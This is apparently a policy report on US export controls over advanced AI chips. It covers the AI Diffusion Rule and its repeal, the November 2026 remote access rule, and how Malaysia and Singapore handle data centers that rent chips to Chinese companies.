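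A company with universal approval could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s could place up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. It would need to use at least four middle-tier countries to reach the full 25%.

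These limits applied only to companies with universal approval, and they were proportions, so a company that doubled its fleet in Virginia could also double its fleet in Malaysia. The percentages alone would not have kept frontier training out of the middle tier, because 70,000 H100s are enough to train a 10^26 FLOP model in about six weeks.

BIS dealt with that by restricting how the chips could be used. Without BIS's permission, an approved operator of either kind could not train a closed model using 10^26 operations or more outside the top tier, "in whole or in part". It also could not rent out chips in any location to a customer headquartered outside the top tier for such training. The operator could still run finished models, and could fine-tune a large model using up to 25% of its original training compute.

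BIS also anticipated that one company might own the chips and another run them. The owner had to apply for approval, and a separate operator needed approval as well. Applicants for national approval had to show they could verify that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Every approved operator had to report its chips twice a year, and nationally approved ones also had to list their customers.

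The American developer that rents in Abu Dhabi to escape a cap at home would have run into this condition if it rented from an approved operator. Whether Emirati or American, that operator could not have allowed a training run of 10^26 FLOP on a closed model. But the developer could have gone to Norway or Japan, where the rule set no limit on the size of an American company's training runs. If the US had capped training at home, the rule would have steered such developers towards close allies, with which Washington might have more easily negotiated a common limit.

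### Weights made abroad

The rule also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more, whatever the destination country. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was headquartered outside the top tier. Companies headquartered in the top tier could store such weights in most of the world without a licence if they met the security requirements. Customers everywhere could still use the models over the internet.

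BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule to cover model weights produced abroad. The rule treated a data center as a manufacturing plant, the controlled chips as a "major component" of the plant, and the weights as its product. The United States claimed jurisdiction solely because of the chips' origin, so an Indian company that trained a large closed model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips would have needed US permission to send the weights to a partner in Dubai, even if no American had taken part in the training.

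BIS exempted open models, whose weights are published. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open one. Each stronger open release would therefore have raised the compute threshold for controlling closed models.

### The case for the rule

BIS argued that AI models could soon help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and that the largest models posed the greatest risk. Every cluster or set of weights abroad added to the chance of theft or diversion, even in a friendly country. Weights were the worst case because a thief needs to copy them only once. Chinese companies had already bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, so a licence requirement for China alone was easy to get around. A worldwide requirement would let BIS see where the chips went and attach conditions.

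BIS also wanted the most advanced model weights and the largest clusters to spread in stages, so that governments and developers would have time to study each generation of models and work on safeguards before it was widely available. The agency offered approvals as well as quotas because it accepted that other countries would benefit from AI and that American companies might need large clusters abroad.

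In *Silent Saboteurs*, the research firm Rhodium Group inferred from the rule's design that it was also meant to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. The requirement that approved operators remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains fits that reading.

### Objections from allies, industry and analysts

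Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Rhodium Group objected that this fractured the EU's internal market. A German cloud company that expanded from Frankfurt to Warsaw would have gone from facing almost no limits to needing an approval or a licence. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Harithas (2025) predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would be bitter about their exclusion after years of supporting American security policy.

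Harithas suspected that BIS had chosen countries partly for how well they enforced controls on re-exports, which is close to what BIS said. Its two criteria were measures against diversion and an environment in which companies would use AI to advance shared security interests. The first criterion is a defensible way to decide which countries can safeguard chips, but BIS did not explain how Poland had failed to meet it.

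Industry objected to the rule over cost and location. Rhodium Group thought some of the ratios and caps on where companies could place chips defied market logic. Harithas counted 19 certification and policy requirements for approval. Large American cloud companies already met many of them, while companies in the middle tier often had Chinese equipment to replace.

Defenders of the rule replied that it would affect few countries, since most AI data centers were already in the top tier. Harithas's own figures, based on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put more than half of capacity in the United States and more than 75% in the top tier, including the United States. The rule's percentages would have changed little at first for a company whose data centers followed that pattern. Harithas answered that Malaysia, India, Saudi Arabia and others had based their plans on growth, and that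 forbidding a country to compete is different from telling it that it would never have won. His answer explains why those countries would resent the rule, but it does not refute the defenders' point about numbers.

Harithas also argued that the quota would shrink as chips improved, from about 50,000 H100s to 21,987 B200s, or 13,192 of the later GB300s. This is partly confused, because BIS fixed the quota in TPP, so a country that bought fewer, faster chips would have had the same computing power. Its share of a growing world total would have shrunk, which is roughly what BIS intended.

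He worried more about how countries would respond. He thought middle-tier countries might together build a modest AI industry, good enough to reduce their dependence on Washington. They might also turn to open models, whose published weights were exempt from the export control. China is the largest contributor to open models, so the rule could have strengthened China's lead in them, even though it was meant to protect the American lead in AI. BIS had considered open models and judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best of them were weaker than the best closed models. A week after the rule appeared, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open model that Rhodium Group considered comparable to OpenAI's o1.

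### Suspension and repeal

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit agency, quotes the department's view that the policies were "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI.

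The replacement was delayed. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News. In May 2026 GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

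BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that introduced its controls on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that BIS removed the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. By then the United States had lifted licence requirements for some companies in the UAE, a middle-tier country under the rule.

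### What an unenforced rule can show

The rule was never enforced, so it produced no evidence about displacement and tested neither BIS's forecasts nor its critics'. BIS set up a public dashboard to track how much of each quota it had licensed, but last updated it on January 15, 2025, the day the rule was published. Nobody knows whether operators would have complied, whether host governments would have offered commitments, or whether the middle tier would have drifted away as Harithas feared.

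Some companies may have bought chips early to avoid the quotas. Malaysia's imports of processors from Taiwan jumped in March and April 2025, just before the May deadline. But the first large Blackwell shipments came at about the same time, and the trade figures can't separate the two causes.

The later Chinese leases are a better test of how the rule might have worked. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta would have needed a licence, but would have used only about a tenth of Indonesia's quota. Aolani's planned 36,000 B200s for ByteDance come to more than one and a half times Malaysia's quota, so Aolani would have needed either national approval, which would have barred it from training a large closed model for a Chinese customer, or almost all of a doubled quota. In Japan, Tencent's provider would have had to promise not to rent its chips for such training, although Tencent could still have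 used them for inference or smaller models. A Chinese developer that planned to publish its weights might have argued that the promise did not cover its model. If BIS could have detected violations, the rule would have made the largest of these deals much harder and had little effect on the smaller ones.

No court ruled on whether BIS could control weights that a foreign company had trained in its own country. Companies and allied governments protested the rule before its main requirements applied to anyone, and a new administration set it aside with a press release. A training cap that depended on a similar rule abroad could be reversed in the same way, and developers deciding whether to sign a five-year lease overseas would take that into account.

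According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the rule: a licence exception for companies that develop, make or store advanced chips, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for those chips. The worldwide scope matters more for a training cap because US export law still covers these chips in every country, even though the country tiers are gone. A later administration could therefore attach new conditions to the chips without first extending US jurisdiction.

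## The US remote access rule of November 2026

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for chips going to data centers that rent to Chinese companies on a large scale. The rule narrowed the distinction BIS had drawn in 2009 between selling a chip and renting out its use. Under US export law, that distinction had allowed Aolani to plan a $2.5 billion cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia.

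### Why renting was not exporting

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether export rules applied to firms that let customers run programs on the firms' computers over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that they generally did not, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology and so exports nothing. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. The reply was an advisory opinion, which applies the rules to one company's facts.

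The letter left some limits in place. An American provider still needed a licence if it knew its service would directly help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries. A provider that sent its customers controlled software for connecting to the service was exporting that software.

BIS also considered computers that had left the United States under conditions. One licence exception barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, even remotely. BIS said that the bar still applied when a cloud company owned such a machine, but waived it where the cloud spread work over many machines and nobody could tell which one a customer was using. So the agency already had a way to restrict remote use, by attaching a condition to the hardware, and gave it up for pooled systems as impractical. (A customer that reserves 36,000 chips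 for years is much easier to follow.)

In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS applied the same reasoning to software that customers use on a provider's server without downloading it. As a result, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data center could give remote access to customers in places where sending the hardware would have required a licence.

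### The headquarters test for sales

Since November 17, 2023, the headquarters test for chip sales has applied to companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, and to their subsidiaries abroad. A sale to ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence, but Oracle could install the same chips in Johor and rent them to that subsidiary without one.

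In January 2025 BIS moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule. After BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, exporters asked whether they could sell the chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. On May 31, 2026, BIS said that they still needed licences. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) says that this also applies to servers containing the chips.

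Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* says that some companies may have broken the rule by accident during that year of confusion. It notes that BIS had pointed readers to its procedure for reporting their own violations, and suggests that exporters review their recent sales.

The May guidance also said that "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using their existing chips "until further notice". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* said this gave operators some comfort. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had neither defined a bona fide operator nor given a timeline.

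By then BIS was already controlling remote access through individual licences. According to Morgan Lewis, when BIS began reviewing some chip sales to China case by case in early 2026, it required buyers to screen their own customers so that prohibited parties could not access the chips remotely. But that condition could apply only to companies that needed a licence, and Malaysian cloud companies generally did not need one.

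### What now needs a licence

BIS filed the remote access rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

In this rule, BIS went back to putting conditions on the hardware and did not declare renting to be an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that the chips will serve a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or to those companies' subsidiaries. This applies wherever the data center is located.

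Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 5,000 H100s from a server maker in Taiwan and plans to rent them all to a Chinese developer. If the server maker knows of the plan, it must apply for a licence before shipping. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it may approve the deal, perhaps with conditions.

If the cloud company buys the chips for Malaysian customers and signs the Chinese developer a year later, it must get the licence itself. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though no chip has moved. In this case, the rule comes very close to regulating the rental itself. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, including a company that had no part in the original purchase.

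The rule also covers indirect access. If the Malaysian company leases its chips to a Singaporean reseller, and the reseller sublets them to the Chinese developer, the chips still need a licence. A supplier cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign product either. US export law often exempts foreign-made goods that contain small amounts of American content, but Morrison Foerster reports that companies cannot rely on that exemption here.

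Much of the rule depends on what the supplier knows. In export law, "knowledge" covers both certainty and awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. Chip exporters and data centers must also investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. In 2009, BIS had told cloud companies that they didn't have to ask about their customers.

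### What 12 million TPP can train

"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of the chips involved. In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

It is about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, each with a TPP of around 36,000. That many Blackwell chips would fit in five of the 32 racks that INF Tech used in Jakarta.

An H100 has a peak of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster at the threshold could therefore perform:

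758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is roughly a fortieth of 10^26 FLOP. A developer would have to run such a cluster for more than ten years to reach 10^26. Doing the arithmetic at 8 bits instead of 16 would roughly double the speed, but it would still take about five years.

The threshold is therefore far too low to single out frontier training. That fits BIS's aim of restricting the running of advanced models as well as their training, since a few thousand chips can serve many users. All four rentals with published hardware figures exceed the threshold. The table treats INF Tech's chips as B200s and, as before, assumes eight H100s per server in the hard-drive case.

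| Renter and place | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, Japan | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 1.3 billion | 108 |

A customer might try to split its rentals into blocks too small to need a licence. Chinese companies would need to spread the 1.03 million H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's median estimate across about 1,360 data centers to keep them all under the threshold.

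An operator also cannot make one large rental count as several small ones by splitting it among neighbouring buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company runs ten halls in Johor as one system, a rental of 700 H100s in each hall counts as a rental of 7,000. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether BIS would add their sites together, and whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

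A harder case is a developer that rents from ten unrelated operators and connects the machines with its own software. The operators have not linked the machines and may not know about each other. Because the chips are scattered, this arrangement would probably suit inference and small experiments better than frontier training.

Whether an operator exceeds the threshold can also depend on whether it counts several Chinese tenants in one hall together or separately. Two tenants with 400 H100s each exceed it only if counted together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to supplying "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so operators have reason to ask for clarification during the comment period.

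### Recommender systems and existing rentals

The remote access licence does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance presumably benefits most, since TikTok depends on such a system.

The exemption depends on what the chips are used for, but a customer that had rented 10,000 chips for recommendations could train a language model on them instead. Distinguishing training from inference would not be enough to catch this, because companies train recommender systems too. The operator would have to distinguish language model training from recommender training, possibly without seeing the customer's code.

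Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The deadline is for obtaining the licence, so even an operator that applies promptly depends on how quickly BIS decides.

A cluster of the size that Aolani planned for ByteDance, if it were already running, could complete two training runs of 10^26 FLOP in the ninety days before the deadline. If the operator never got a licence, the stated consequence would be trouble buying more chips, which would not by itself shut down the ones it already had.

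### Five countries and the exemption for US companies

BIS added a separate licence requirement for all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores licence requirements for some older groups of countries.

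Four of the five are in Southeast Asia, where most of the reported rentals took place. Japan is not on the list, although Tencent agreed to rent chips there. Tencent's provider may still need a licence, because the remote access requirement applies everywhere, including Japan.

Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, do not need the five-country licence if the exporter files reports. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not cover the remote access requirement. Oracle can therefore bring chips into Johor for its Malaysian customers without a licence, but it needs one if it knows the chips will provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP.

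A Malaysian rival needs a licence for the Malaysian customers as well. Whatever BIS intended, this gives American operators an advantage in the five countries. Washington can give orders to them directly, so if they gain market share, enforcing a later US training cap would depend less on chip controls.

In the rule, BIS also warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export control system. The department may also blacklist the foreign companies involved or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions could hurt manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI, which gives a government a reason to act against a data center it might otherwise welcome.

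### How US law reaches a foreign-owned building

The remote access rule applies to a Malaysian company in Malaysia because of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to certain goods made abroad. These goods are covered if they are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product.

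US export law applies to an Nvidia chip in Johor, even if the chip has never been in the United States, because it was designed with American software and made partly with American machines. A factory in Taiwan makes the chip, and another company there builds it into a server and ships it to Malaysia.

A foreign direct product rule also specifies which products and destinations it covers. The one for advanced computing covers chips above set performance levels anywhere in the world. Other versions have narrower targets, and BIS added more in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). US law still applies to a chip in a Malaysian data center, but Malaysian law governs the building and its power supply, and BIS cannot seize the servers without Malaysia's cooperation.

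If an operator in Johor ignores the rule and rents 10,000 newly installed H100s to a Chinese developer, the rental breaks US law. Because General Prohibition 10 also covers those who knowingly help, the operator may lose its maintenance contractor, and its bank may become concerned. Fines and prison sentences matter mainly to people who travel to the United States or keep assets there.

BIS's strongest measure against the operator itself is the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers anywhere need a licence to send a listed company goods that US export law covers, which in practice could end its supply of Nvidia chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes a policy under which BIS can list a foreign company that trains models for Chinese firms if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even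 when the company has broken no export rule.

These threats work best on an operator that wants to keep growing. A company with one cluster and one customer has less to lose, because its chips will run for years. If the lease pays well enough, it might accept never buying from Nvidia again, although it would still need spare parts and someone willing to repair the servers.

### Criticism of the rule

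The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calling the rule "an important step". Shortly before, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department push back against its critics.

*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) raised doubts about BIS's capacity to enforce the rule, the choice of countries and the cost of compliance. The doubt about capacity is reasonable, because BIS's enforcement staff did not begin compiling a list of countries that host chips for remote Chinese users until the summer of 2026. The agency therefore probably has no complete inventory of the rentals it now has to license. It also has to handle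 the monthly reports and the licence applications for five more countries.

The rule partly addresses this by making suppliers and operators do most of the checking. Nvidia and the large server makers have a lot to lose, and they see most big orders before BIS does. Clusters of tens of thousands of chips are also expensive enough to leave a trail of loans, power contracts and press reports. The rule is likely to be much weaker near its threshold, where a rental involves a few racks and an unknown customer.

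BIS's commitment to the rule is also unclear. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The unusual authorship may only reflect a dispute within the administration, and White House backing could even help with enforcement. But BIS's staff will have to decide what the rule's terms mean and which cases to pursue.

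Hidden ownership is a more serious weakness. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) discusses a different BIS rule, which extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but the practical difficulty is similar. The law firm found that no commercial screening tool could add up ownership stakes across blacklists. It also warned that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might bar companies from obtaining the ownership data BIS wants.

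The headquarters test is simpler in one respect, since it requires finding one ultimate parent rather than adding up minority stakes. The parent is easy to identify for ByteDance, but much harder for a company like the one the hard-drive developer registered in Kuala Lumpur at the data center's request. The knowledge standard would help BIS if BIS could prove that the data center had made such a request, but an operator that is genuinely deceived has not broken the rule. A developer that actually moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore may also fall outside the test, even if the same people keep doing the same work.

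Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators have a decent defence for rentals that began before November, because BIS had told the industry in writing that supplying computing capacity was not an export. Six months before the rule, BIS also told bona fide operators that they could keep using their chips.

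The government also has an argument, because the 2009 opinion was about the service and gave no blanket permission to ship hardware abroad regardless of the customer. Since 2023, chips "for" companies headquartered in China have required a licence. If a cloud company ordered chips only because a Chinese tenant had agreed to rent them, as Indosat did for INF Tech, a government lawyer could claim that the chips were for the tenant. That reading is strained, since lawyers who looked at the INF Tech deal considered it legal, and BIS knew about such rentals for years without objecting. The 90-day provision lets BIS pressure these operators without having to win in court, because it threatens their future purchases.

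Another objection to such controls is that they drive customers to Chinese chips. If ByteDance cannot rent Blackwells in Johor, it has more reason to buy from Huawei, which can use the revenue to improve its products. In the short run, Huawei makes too few chips to replace much of the lost compute, and Epoch AI's estimate of its output suggests that most displaced customers would have to wait or do less. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries that need a licence to have advanced chips made in foreign factories, which restricts another source of supply. The objection is stronger over five or ten years, and nobody has good evidence yet about how fast Chinese production will grow.

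### The Remote Access Security Act

Export law lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, even if no one had shipped a chip or changed its use.

The act would matter most for clusters that have served the same Chinese customer since before November 2026. For these clusters, BIS has no new shipment to license, and its claim about the old one is disputed. Under the act, BIS could order the operator to stop providing access and punish it for continuing. The act would also protect the rule from the argument that BIS had stretched a law about goods to cover a service.

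The bill was still waiting in the Senate in mid-November. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The November rule could reduce the pressure to pass it, although a new administration can withdraw a rule much more easily than it can get a statute repealed. Even if the bill passed, it would only give BIS the power to control remote access, and a later administration could choose not to use that power.

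### From Chinese customers to every developer

A California developer that rents compute in Abu Dhabi to escape a training cap does not need a remote access licence, because its headquarters is in the United States. Washington could extend the rule to such developers by removing the headquarters test and requiring a licence for any customer that plans to train above the cap. The Emirati cloud company would then have to apply to BIS before accepting the job, or risk losing its future chips.

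Applying the present threshold to everyone would be impractical, because thousands of businesses that will never train a frontier model may want to use the equivalent of 758 H100s, and BIS would have to license them all. BIS would need a much higher threshold, and TPP is an awkward unit for setting one because it doesn't account for how long the chips run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 514 million TPP if the developer wants to finish in 90 days, but only about 127 million if it can wait a year. A threshold low enough to catch the year-long run would also catch many companies that only do inference.

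The operator would therefore have to keep a running total of the computing each customer used for training. One operator's records would not be enough, because a developer might do half of a run in Abu Dhabi, download the partly trained model and finish in Norway, and each operator would see a job below the cap. Somebody would have to collect the records from both. BIS could make reporting them a condition of receiving chips, but enforcing today's rule takes far less information, since a violation can be established without knowing what the customer computed.

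BIS also cannot use its export powers to limit training runs inside the United States, because a developer that trains on chips in Virginia exports nothing. Congress would have to pass a domestic law to do that. If that law bound American developers wherever they trained, the chip rule would mainly be needed for foreign developers and for Americans who tried to hide a run abroad.

The justification would have to change as well. BIS defends the remote access rule on the grounds that arms-embargoed countries might use advanced AI for purposes such as developing weapons or conducting cyberattacks. That reasoning does not cover an American or French developer in Abu Dhabi. The US government would have to argue that a sufficiently large training run is dangerous no matter who carries it out, and host governments could reasonably ask whether it was enforcing the same limit in Virginia.

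## Malaysia and Singapore as host states

The November rule generally requires a US licence to supply advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Malaysia has most of the data centers, many of them in the southern state of Johor, while many of the companies that buy the chips are based in Singapore. BIS can refuse new chips to both countries, but inside them it depends on what the host governments are able and willing to do.

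### Why Johor

Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, which became Southeast Asia's first data center hub because it had undersea cables, reliable power and many multinational customers. But Singapore is a small island that imports nearly all its energy. In 2019, when data centers were using about 7% of the country's electricity, the government stopped approving new ones. It began accepting applications again in 2022, but in 2023 it awarded only about 80 megawatts in total to four winning bids. Aolani's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s would need roughly that much power, including cooling.

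Companies that could not build in Singapore went to Johor, which has more than 25 times as much land, and where land and electricity are cheaper. Johor is close enough for ordinary cloud services, with signals reaching Singapore in a few milliseconds, and has the power and space for training AI models.

According to Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, the region was also politically attractive because its governments said they were neutral and wanted business from both Washington and Beijing. Malaysia also required no licence to import AI chips and did not make data centers disclose their end users, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*.

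### Capacity, investment and tenants

Malaysia has far more data center capacity on paper than in operation. Teoh puts existing capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. In early November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country's 117 data centers had a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, roughly 17 times as much (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Only 55 of the 117 approved projects are operating, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

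The larger number is a poor forecast. Electricity demand in all of peninsular Malaysia peaked at about 20,000 megawatts in 2024. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign up for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, because the possible profit outweighs the penalty for not using it.

Investment has grown about as fast as the plans. Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion for data centers since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of investment in 86 data center and cloud projects, up from RM1.25 billion in all of 2021. These projects made up 35.2% of all investment approved in those nine months.

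Approvals may have slowed before Washington acted. Teoh puts approvals for the first half of 2026 at RM95.8 billion. If that figure and the nine-month total count the same kinds of project, approvals fell from a quarterly average of nearly RM48 billion in the first half to RM27.7 billion in the third quarter.

Teoh cites an industry estimate that about half of the operating capacity serves the Chinese market. Nobody can check that figure against official records, since Malaysia doesn't collect the names of end users. American companies also have a large presence. Google has a US$15 billion project, and Oracle runs the Johor cluster that it rents to ByteDance.

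Until November 2026, the main limit on Chinese customers came from Nvidia, which requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. An operator that exceeds this limit risks losing its supply of chips but does not violate Malaysian law.

Mustaffa's industry sources say some of the Chinese business is social media and e-commerce hosting rather than AI training, which would leave the data centers that do it less exposed to the US rule.

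### What Malaysian law covers

Malaysia's main law on AI chips applies when they leave the country. On July 14, 2025, its head of export controls issued a directive on the export, transhipment and transit of high-performance AI chips, summarised in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). Exporters of US-made chips now need a permit. Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that an item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025).

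The ministry based the directive on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" power over goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. Section 12 concerns goods that someone knows or reasonably believes may help spread weapons of mass destruction, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. This makes it an awkward basis for a general permit rule, because an exporter who believes its chips will be used for video recommendations in Shanghai could argue that section 12 does not apply.

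The directive would not have affected the Chinese engineers with the 60 hard drives either, because they left the chips in the data center. Johari accepted the same limit on November 12, 2026, when reporters asked about Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company suspected of channelling chips to Chinese users. If such a company buys chips for its own use in data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". His reasoning resembles BIS's 2009 advice that renting out a computer does not count as exporting it.

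That day he also said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that people planning a data center would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of chips coming in. The government could use this information to build an inventory, which BIS seems to lack. It still wouldn't know who rents the chips or what they compute, unless the final law requires more disclosure.

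On export controls, Malaysia has promised the United States much more than its own law provides. The two countries signed a trade agreement in October 2025, the text of which is in *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, from Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia is to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". It must also stop Malaysian companies from weakening those controls or supplying what American companies may not, and is to cooperate towards restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the US Entity List.

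The ministry described this much more modestly to Malaysians. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says that Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation on sensitive goods and technology, and that Malaysian law governs any implementation. The claim about Malaysian law is fair, because the article commits Malaysia to act "through its domestic regulatory process". But the description of the article as mere cooperation leaves out the promise to align with American controls, which is the part that matters most for Johor.

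Even under the stronger reading, the promise's effect on rentals is debatable. The November rule puts its conditions on chips, so a promise to align with US export controls plausibly includes it. But "in force" could mean in force when Malaysia signed, a year before BIS wrote the rule. A Malaysian inspector would also need a Malaysian statute or regulation to demand a data center's customer list, because a promise between governments does not by itself grant that power.

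### What Singaporean law covers

Singapore's government says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that companies should still take these controls into account, and that the state will act if they get around them through fraud or otherwise break Singaporean law.

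A Singaporean company that lies to an American server manufacturer about where the servers it orders will go or who will use them may commit fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A false customs declaration can be a separate offence. If the company truthfully says that it will install the servers in Johor for a Chinese tenant, it has committed no fraud, and any objection would have to come from the manufacturer or BIS.

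Between February 2025 and July 2026, prosecutors used these powers to charge four people and four companies with offences that included fraud in the purchase of servers. The ministry reported the charges, and a court has yet to rule on them.

The November rule should make Singapore's approach more useful to the United States. Suppliers must now investigate whether a data center will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, so they will ask buyers more questions. A buyer in Singapore that answers falsely could face fraud charges there, even though Singapore has not adopted the American rule.

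Cases are hard to prove in Singapore because most of the hardware never enters the country. Companies there accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used in the country, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Police can examine the purchase order in Singapore, but they need other countries' records to learn where the servers went.

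### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed International is a Singaporean cloud company and Nvidia customer. Malaysian company filings show that it owns Speedmatrix, which rents data center space in Johor. According to Tan, The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. Malaysian law did not require YTL, Speedmatrix or Alibaba to tell the government about Alibaba's reported use of the chips.

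American officials allege that Megaspeed diverted advanced chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Shipping the chips there without a licence would have broken US law, whereas Alibaba's use of them over a network while they stayed in Johor would generally have been legal before November 2026. Evidence that Alibaba used particular chips in Johor is therefore evidence that those chips weren't smuggled. Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes US export law extremely seriously.

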